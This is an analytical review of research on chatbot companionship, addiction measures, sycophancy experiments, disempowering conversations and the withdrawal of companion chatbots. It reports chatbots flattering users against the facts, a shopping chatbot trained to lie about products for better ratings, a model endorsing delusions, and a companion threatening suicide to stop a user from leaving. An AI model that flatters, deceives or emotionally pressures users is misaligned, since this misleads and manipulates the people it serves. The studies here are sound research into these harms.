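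At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap tended to widen over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

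In many friendships, too, the novelty fades and the attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues fairly reply that in a good friendship people also come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot each week. The evidence on sadness is weaker. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at that loss.

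Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting had changed, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This can't be read as a rate of addiction, because sorting people by whether two measures rose or fell will put some in each of the four groups even if the changes are mostly noise. The comparison between the assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional instead of political, there was about one more for every 11 people.

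Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, and the most effusive model put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly below the level that produced the most attachment. Developers who choose between models by asking users to rate single conversations would tend to favour that sort of warmth, because users would give their ratings before its appeal wore off.

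### Why heavy use is not enough

Clinicians assess addiction by looking for impaired control, failed attempts to cut down, distress when the activity is unavailable, and continued use despite harm. Hours of use are a poor measure of control. Clinicians would worry more about a woman who talks to a chatbot for forty minutes a night and has been trying to give it up for months than about a housebound man who talks to one for four hours a day, enjoys it, and stops at once when a friend rings.

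*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up a five-week trial in which 89 adults used chatbots for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 carried on as usual. At the end of the five weeks, the first group felt more attached to the chatbots, but neither group had become measurably more dependent. A year later, the researchers surveyed 114 of the 149 participants and found no significant difference between the groups in dependence, problematic use or loneliness. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale for problematic use. But those who had dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental health condition, so the survey may have missed the people most at risk.

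In the follow-up, problematic use was more closely linked to using AI to manage feelings than to using it often. This supports the point about hours, but less than it seems to. Suh and colleagues measured both things at the same time, and they based their scale on a questionnaire that counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety as a sign of a problem, so some of the link comes from the scale itself.

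Trials may also understate the risk because participants who use a chatbot at a researcher's request may never feel as drawn to it as people who seek one out. The users who describe themselves as addicted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) had sought out their chatbots.

### Offering people limits on their own use

A more direct test would measure whether people use chatbots more than they want to. Asking them is unreliable, because some people call any guilty pleasure an addiction and others deny a real one. Economists can instead offer people limits on their own future use and see whether they accept. A limit only removes options, so it is of no use to someone who expects to stick to her plans. A person who accepts one presumably expects to give in to temptation, as someone with present bias would.

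In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used this method to study phone and social media use. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) explains that they gave some of their 1,933 participants a function for setting daily time limits on each app. Participants chose their own limits but usually could not override them immediately. Social media use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, according to REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction*.

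Allcott and colleagues tested separately for habit by offering some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their social media use during a three-week period. They told participants about the offer three weeks in advance. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media today makes people want it more tomorrow. Anyone who understood this had a reason to cut down as soon as they heard about the offer, because the money would then be easier to earn. The economists concluded that people give little thought to how their habits form. Using an economic model, they attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

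The design misses people who don't foresee their own weakness, because they will see no need for a limit. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking people to predict their use and comparing the predictions with their actual use. The limit also has to be hard to escape. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools for digital self-control, reports that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, and cites Apple's Screen Time as a tool whose limits are easy to ignore.

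Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind with chatbots. Zhao and colleagues came close, but they decided how long people would abstain and paid them to do it, so agreeing to take part did not indicate a self-control problem. Their evidence on habit is mixed. Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group said they were using AI less than the others, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference.

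A chatbot version of such a trial could offer users a rule like the one the companion user made on Sunday, with no companion chat after eleven and no way to cancel until morning. If many users accepted and then spent fewer nights talking, that would be good evidence, much better than their total hours, that they had been using the chatbot more than they wanted.

A trial of optional limits on late-night chatbot use would not settle which of a user's wishes should prevail. Economists who describe this use as a self-control problem side with the user who set the limit over the same user at midnight. The trial would rest on the assumption that they are right to do so, and its results would be no reason to impose the limit on someone who declined it.

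### Rare harms and long habits

A trial can also miss the rare, severe harms that people fear most. Suppose that talking to a chatbot triggered a severe breakdown in one user in 10,000 each month. Researchers in the French trial instructed about 6,000 people to talk to one, so they would probably have seen no cases. Among ten million users, there would be a thousand cases a month. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, accepts that some groups of users become dependent or withdraw from other people, but says that nobody has yet measured how often chatbots cause this in a whole population.

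Researchers cannot assign people to years of chatbot companionship, so to study long-term use they have to follow people who chose it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so they were evidently able to stop, though they may have been less attached in the first place. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey.

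## Experiments on flattering chatbots and self-deception

A chatbot's user may become lonely or attached, and she may also form a false idea of herself or her work. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. A sycophantic chatbot may give up a correct answer when the user objects, or tell someone who has behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. The user usually enjoys this at the time, and any harm comes later.

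### How users' approval produces flattery

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. Users who score an answer right after reading it don't yet know how the advice will turn out, so flattery can raise the score as easily as accuracy can.

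In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

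The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and relied on the users' reactions. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

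OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Experiments do confirm that users rate some flattery favourably, but only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created several versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. About 400 people each used one version to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary model, but rated the versions told to flatter no higher than the ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people enjoyed an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less than an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older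 ones.

The unmodified model in Naveed and Fain's study was still often sycophantic on tests designed to provoke sycophancy. It agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of opinion questions, compared with 54.8% for the version told to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the unmodified model was right 59.6% of the time and the accuracy-first version 81.9%. Rates of sycophancy in real conversations seem to be lower. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgements, and in many ordinary conversations the user may be right, so agreeing with them would not be sycophantic.

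### Advice about quarrels

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests ran between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

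Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. They told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the first version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

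In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where the Reddit forum had judged them in the wrong, and read a single reply. The effect on how right they felt was larger, at 2.0 and 1.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Someone who becomes less willing to apologise has been misled only if they owed an apology, and nobody established who was to blame in the real conflicts. The imagined disputes are better evidence on that point because they at least had an outside verdict.

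### Certainty, self-regard and decisions

Flattery can also affect how people see themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views or one told to question them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Overall, short conversations with validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging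 one highly biased.

The third experiment separated praise from information. The greater certainty came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This suggests that a chatbot could mislead someone without praising them. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments.

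Ordinary chatbots can encourage false confidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The unmodified chatbot hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. Agreement does unusual harm in this task, because people find the rule by testing cases that might prove them wrong.

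Conlon and Schwardmann tested a much wider range of decisions and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or an extra-sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. The extra-sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than deciding alone.

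Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something even from slanted advice and correct for the slant. The correction works if people know roughly how slanted the advice is. It may be harder when they ask a chatbot about their own talent or conduct, because they want a particular answer and have given the chatbot only their side.

### From one conversation to a lasting belief

Most of these researchers measured beliefs within minutes of the conversation. Someone who feels blameless at the end of a chat may feel guilty a few days later, especially after talking to a friend. Cheng and colleagues also recorded what people intended to do in their real conflicts, but not whether they later apologised.

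The longest trial only partly supports the fear that flattering chatbots cause lasting self-deception. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot did not come to rate themselves further above the average person than users of the neutral one. They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. The inflated self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues found may therefore fade or depend on the topic.

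Random assignment also removes people's choice of company, which is part of what makes self-deception last. People who deceive themselves return to whoever praises them and avoid the friend who might not. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This result doesn't show how many would keep choosing it for a year, or would stop showing their work to anyone else.

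Evidence about longer spirals comes from other methods. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even an ideal reasoner can become nearly certain of something false because a sycophantic chatbot endorses each bolder version of an idea. The model doesn't show how often this happens. In the conversations studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. Because the study started from cases that went badly, it can't show how many people receive similar praise and dismiss it.

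Researchers could study people like the novelist by randomly assigning writers to flattering or frank feedback, asking them to predict how publishers will respond, and comparing the predictions with the replies a year later. They would also need to record whether each writer submitted the book to publishers.

### Ratings made after the outcome is known

If immediate ratings reward flattery, developers could ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper can't. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K, a very high resolution, and none on sale has it. If the chatbot falsely says one does, the pleased shopper buys it and gives a high rating before finding out the truth at home.

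Waiting for real consequences would be slow and would sometimes mean letting people come to harm, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what the shopper would do and what would happen next. They collected the rating after revealing that outcome. A chatbot can improve an immediate rating by lying about a product, because that rating depends on what the shopper expects. Lying can't improve the later rating in the same way, since the simulated outcome depends on what the product is actually like. Language models also stood in for the human raters during training.

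Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. In the table, utility is −1 for a purchase that doesn't meet the buyer's needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with 1 meaning the buyer got the lowest price. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the item.

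| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at the time, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing than to follow the first one.

Rating advice in hindsight amounts to asking the later self, who has the television at home, instead of the earlier self, who is still hoping. Parfit complained that later selves have no vote. This method gives them a say during training, though a model provides the rating on their behalf.

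The shopper's later self is easy to consult because she wants the same television as before and just knows more. Liang and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed. If the advice changed what people valued, a high rating in hindsight might only mean that they had become easy to please, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues found with relying on final preferences. Hindsight also helps only if people learn the truth. A writer who is told that her novel is wonderful and never submits it may rate the praise just as highly ten years later.

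### Can a user consent to being misled?

Users who receive flattery differ in how well they meet Mill's condition that consent be voluntary and undeceived.

A user who believes he is getting an honest opinion is like the man at the bridge, because he lacks a fact that would probably change what he does. In his case, however, the chatbot itself has misled him. A company that corrects the chatbot is not interfering with his choice, and it can't defend the flattery by saying he agreed to it. Many users are probably in this position. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called flattering chatbots fair or objective, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research suggesting that people rarely notice sycophancy as it happens. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people easily told very sycophantic chatbots from others, but they had been asked to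 rate them, and a user absorbed in his own quarrel is not looking for sycophancy.

Another user suspects flattery and prefers not to check. He resembles a man who has heard that the bridge may be unsafe and crosses without asking, so Mill would allow only a warning. Choosing not to know can be reasonable, as when someone declines a genetic test for an incurable disease, but this user may think that his suspicion protects him. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that it might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot a little less, but were about as sure they were right as those who saw no banner, and no more willing to make amends. The estimates leave room for a small protective effect. If they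 are roughly correct, this user has agreed to a pleasant conversation but not to the change in his judgement, which he does not expect.

A third user openly asks for praise, which need not involve any deception. A nervous best man who asks a friend to tell him that his speech will be a triumph knows that the friend is saying so because he asked. The request becomes a problem if the user hopes to end up believing the praise.

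People can validly agree to have information withheld from them. A patient in a drug trial agrees not to know whether her pills contain the drug, but doctors monitor her and the trial ends. Cheng and colleagues likewise chose fairly minor conflicts for their live experiment and told everyone afterwards that they had assigned the chatbot's opinion in advance. Someone who asks a chatbot to mislead her indefinitely has no such protection. If the deception works, she also won't know there is anything to withdraw from, so her failure to object is no evidence that she still agrees. Mill made the same point about the slave, whose staying is no evidence of consent because he cannot leave.

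The comparison with slavery is imperfect because she can probably remember what she asked for and can ask for a frank opinion the next day, so her consent carries some weight. Like the smoker's consent to a later illness, it carries less if the deception leads her to act before she is likely to reconsider and her later self is harmed as a result.

### The novelist's evening

The novelist is like the third user, since she asks openly for praise. If she also suspects that her book is weak, she is avoiding the truth as well. One could defend her request by saying that even mistaken confidence is useful, since a runner who wrongly expects to win may run faster. But the runner is going to race anyway, while the novelist's belief may decide whether she resigns in the morning.

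The assistant can encourage her without misleading her. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) rates praise highest when it is specific, rests on evidence and fits the merit of the work. If the dialogue is good, the assistant can say so and point to a scene. It can also write her an extravagant toast, provided it makes clear that the toast is not its opinion of the book. The experiment with warning banners suggests that the praise might influence her despite such a label, although the participants were seeking advice and had not asked for flattery.

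So the assistant should also tell her she may want a frank reading before she resigns, and offer one. If she declines, the assistant has no reason to keep repeating it. It also doesn't need to volunteer a warning if she asks for the same toast at her launch party, when the book is already in the shops and she has nothing left to decide that night.

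## Conversation records, interviews and the withdrawal of companions

Unlike trials, records of ordinary use show what people choose to do with chatbots, including decisions that no researcher could ethically assign, such as whether to leave a husband. But most records end before anyone knows how the decision turned out, so they contain little from the later self who has to live with it.

### Ratings at the time and regret afterwards

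Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They say a conversation disempowers a user if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential to disempower, such as those in which Claude endorsed a delusion or a user let it decide who was right in a quarrel.

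A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model could meet that standard while often confusing mild cases with moderate ones.

The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude could have seriously distorted a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations by the same person, so it is unclear from these figures whether such conversations were spread across many users or concentrated among a few.

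About 1 conversation in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their values with Claude's help. Typically, they had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message Claude had drafted, then said that it had not sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. This regret came too soon after the act for a change of character to explain it. An unwelcome reply might explain it, since someone whose message won back a partner would have less reason to complain about its wording.

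The true rate could be higher or lower. People who regret a message a week later may never tell Claude, so Sharma and colleagues treat their figure as a minimum. But if the larger model wrongly labeled only 1 conversation in 10,000 as showing regret, more than half of the cases would be errors.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had evidently acted against their own values. But users who had apparently come to believe something false gave better ratings than average, and in the December sample most of them went on believing it. A developer who watched only for regret would therefore notice users who wished they had not sent a message but miss those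 who were still deluded.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Some users who adopted false beliefs in conversation with Claude later ended relationships, filed documents or moved home. Some lost money or got into legal trouble. In other conversations, Claude called a user's partner abusive or manipulative and told the user to leave, after hearing only the user's side.

These records show that people make lasting decisions with a chatbot's help, but not whether the decisions are worse as a result. A woman who leaves a violent man on Claude's advice may be much safer. Others would have left anyway, or got the same advice from a friend. To find out whether the chatbot made a difference, researchers would have to follow people who consulted one and similar people who did not, and later ask both groups how things had gone.

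Nobody appears to have done this. It would take decades for someone like the saver, and the current kind of chatbot has existed for only a few years. Researchers could start with decisions whose results appear sooner, such as the novelist's resignation.

### Companions that make it hard to leave

Interviews can reveal more about how a habit develops than a single transcript can. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 25 who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. They recruited participants through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and by writing to people who had posted about their experiences. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers did not have to rely only on participants' memories of what the companions had written.

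The companions' messages coaxed users to keep talking, asked them for care and begged for their love. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide. We cannot tell from sixteen volunteers how often this happens, but one transcript is enough to establish that it can. Mill took people's staying in an arrangement as evidence that it suits them, but a user's return each evening is weaker evidence of that if the companion pleads with her whenever she tries to leave.

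Chen and Hiniker link this behaviour to the companies' interest in keeping users. The transcripts alone cannot establish a motive, since a model trained on romantic fiction might imitate a clinging lover without anyone planning it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave 22 adults a companion that the researchers had built. Over a month, its persistence sometimes made people feel "pushed", although the researchers had nothing to sell. A company that finds such messages in its product and leaves them there is still responsible for them, whatever their cause.

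A user can come to rely too much on a companion even without pressure from it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish how someone relies on a chatbot from the effects on that person. They count reliance as excessive when it becomes compulsive, excludes other people or replaces the user's own judgement. They looked for signs of excessive reliance, and separately for signs of harm, in 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated.

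Signs of overreliance appeared in 72 of the conversations and visible harm in 12. Only about a tenth of users' messages contained a sign of overreliance, so longer conversations were more likely to include at least one. A company that intervened at the first sign would interrupt many people whose conversations show no harm. But transcripts leave out harm that users never mention, such as a friend who has stopped calling. Volunteers donated these intimate conversations, and the heaviest or most ashamed users may have been less willing to share theirs.

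Users' own judgements of their dependence do not match the standard questionnaires either. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week, recruited through a paid survey site and a newsletter for interns. Seventy-four said they were dependent but did not score as dependent on existing scales, many of which are based on ideas about addiction.

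These people may have been using the word loosely, as coffee drinkers do. But participants also thought that handing tasks to a chatbot made people's own abilities fade and left them feeling inadequate, a loss that the scales may not measure. Someone can calmly delegate every email and still become less capable than they wanted to be.

Teenagers make related complaints. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by people aged 13 to 17. The posts described comfort and a chance to explore one's identity, but also dependence and damage to schoolwork, friendships and morals. The complaints about morals suggest that some writers still judged the habit by standards it had not replaced. Users who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilt or obligation,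 so they could find it hard to leave although nothing bound them legally or physically.

The sample cannot show how many teenagers feel this way, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts that combined attachment with distress or attempts to stop, and then told a model to look particularly for passages about dependence. That is a sensible way to learn what dependence is like, but it guarantees that dependent teenagers will dominate the results. Mill never applied his principle to children, so the teenagers' complaints can support protecting them without settling anything about adults.

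### Surveys of companion use

Surveys give a better idea of how many people use chatbots for companionship. Nguyen and colleagues cite figures showing that 4% of American adults do so, and that 10% use them for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% use them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which about a fifth preferred chatting only with AI to talking to real people. It also reports that a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year.

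If lonely people are more likely to take up companion chatbots, surveys would find that users are lonelier than other people even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 900 are lonely, and that 10% of the lonely and 5% of the others take up a chatbot. Then 30 of the 60 users are lonely, compared with about a third of everyone else. Repeating the survey would show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but something else, such as a bereavement, could still cause both.

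### Three withdrawals

Companies have sometimes removed a companion from all its users at once. This resembles a natural experiment, in which an event changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to how they were doing. Even users who would never have volunteered to stop have to stop or look for a replacement.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for all users without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now suggested changing the subject. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied 12,793 posts on Replika forums from that January and February. Negative posts rose from an average of 23 a day to 141. Their share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points, compared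 with a 1-point fall over the same weeks of the previous year.

The comparison with 2022 makes it very likely that the update caused the change on the forums. It is less clear how many users the update distressed. Positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60, so many more people were posting, and people with a grievance had the most reason to post. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard working paper in which the share of posts about mental health rose fivefold after the update, but only from 0.13% to 0.65%. Some of the anger was also ordinary customer anger at losing a paid feature.

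In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they used no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, users rated how much they expected to mourn at 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. These ratings may not predict how users in general would feel, because Replika's chief executive helped to post the survey on its official forums, where devoted users gather, and because people often misjudge how they will feel after a loss.

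In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it within days after protests. It had withdrawn a flattering update to the same model that April. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. Many objected to losing the choice. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate, which resembles the liberal complaint against paternalism.

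*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest can be read as grief from attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. The posts do not support such a sharp division. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one commenter who had cried all morning and another who found that the new model contradicted itself, and the same person could reasonably have both complaints.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts covering both events, but classified users' reasons and demands, not their distress, so the study does not show whether the notice made the loss easier to bear.

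The largest withdrawal took place in China in summer 2026, as a rule against inducing emotional dependence came into force. Tencent closed the custom personas on its Yuanbao app on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed theirs on 15 July, with about ten days' notice. According to Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, Doubao attributed the closure to a "product adjustment". It kept users' data available until 15 October.

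*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 89 discussions on RedNote in which people described trying to keep their companions by copying chat histories and character descriptions to other apps, or by rebuilding the companions on their own computers. Some found that the copy had the old companion's records but seemed like someone else. Others kept their original accounts in case the companion came back. Nobody has counted how many people moved to other apps, but Just Security notes that smaller apps continued to offer personas, so many users may have switched apps rather than stopped using companions.

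### What the grief is evidence of

Distress at losing a companion chatbot does not by itself show whether the chatbot was good or bad for the user. A widow grieves because she has lost someone who mattered to her, and the user may likewise have lost something of value. But smokers also suffer when they stop, and their suffering does not show that cigarettes were doing them good. In the first few weeks, it may be impossible to tell which case the user's distress resembles. The difference should appear later, because many former smokers are glad they stopped, while a widow who has recovered would usually still want her husband back.

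Chen, a Doubao user in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), seems to have suffered from both her attachment to an AI persona and its closure. She had modelled the persona on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The article describes her chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past. When the persona closed, she was overcome by grief but did not stop chatting with AI companions. She moved her data to another ByteDance app and paid to create a new version elsewhere, though it never felt the same.

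Chen also said she would gladly pay to have the Doubao persona back. She may have concluded on reflection that she was better off with it, or she may have kept wanting it after she stopped enjoying it. Asking people whether they miss a companion will not distinguish the two. It would help to ask whether they think their lives have gone better without it, and to check whether they sleep more or see more of their friends.

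Supporters of closing such services cannot fairly blame all the grief on attachment, even though users who never became attached would have lost nothing. A tenant's distress at being evicted does not prove that she should not have made the flat her home. Some of the harm came from how companies withdrew the companions. Replika's companions stayed but turned their users away, which many experienced as rejection, and Qwen shut down its personas without giving users the three months that Doubao allowed for moving theirs. Longer notice might have spared people some of this harm even if the companions still had to be withdrawn.

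A companion exists only as long as a company keeps it running, so anyone who comes to depend on one exposes their later self to a loss they cannot prevent.

If the withdrawals did users good, the benefit would probably have appeared after researchers had finished collecting posts.

| Withdrawal | Notice | Records studied | Records end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | 12,793 Reddit posts | February 2023 |
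| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Little or none | 1,482 posts on X | 14 August 2025 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | 61,846 posts on X, starting in August 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
| Doubao and Qwen personas, July 2026 | About ten days | 89 RedNote discussions | 10 August 2026 |

In March 2023, Replika also restored its earlier users' old companions, so no one could observe how those users would have fared without them. Just Security reports relief after the Chinese closures only among parents who had worried about their children.

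The lack of relieved users in these records is weak evidence that there were none. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and carried the hashtag #keep4o, which someone glad to be rid of the model had little reason to use. Yuan and colleagues searched for terms such as "AI lover" and "chat-history export", which would miss a person who had simply started going to bed earlier. The bias could also hide suffering, because people in the worst state may post nothing or delete what they wrote. Yuan and colleagues selected 34 posts from the period after the closures, but 14 disappeared before the team could collect the discussions. Doubao's users had created more than 8 million personas by May 2024, according to Sixth Tone, and most of those users have not said publicly how they felt.

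Researchers could have learned much more by questioning the same random sample of users before and after the closures. Yuanbao's personas closed two weeks before the others, so researchers could have compared its users with Doubao's during those two weeks. For longer effects, they could have compared people who used personas with people who used the same apps only as assistants. If, a year later, people like the companion user were sleeping better and seeing more of their friends, and did not want to go back, that would be good evidence that the habit had been harming them, though it would not show that anyone had been entitled to end it for them.

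## Companion chatbot laws and the reasons given for protecting users from themselves

China's rule against inducing emotional dependence covers adults as well as children. American states have also begun to regulate companion chatbots, but mostly to protect children. Lawmakers who restrict something people enjoy usually have to explain why, so their laws and arguments are evidence of which reasons for protecting people from themselves they find convincing, or at least expect others to accept.

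### China's rules for users of every age

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the interim measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide what Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, translates as "sustained emotional interaction". Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

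Two articles deal directly with dependence, according to the complete translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 forbids providers from excessively pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also forbids manipulating users psychologically into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Under article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them dependent.

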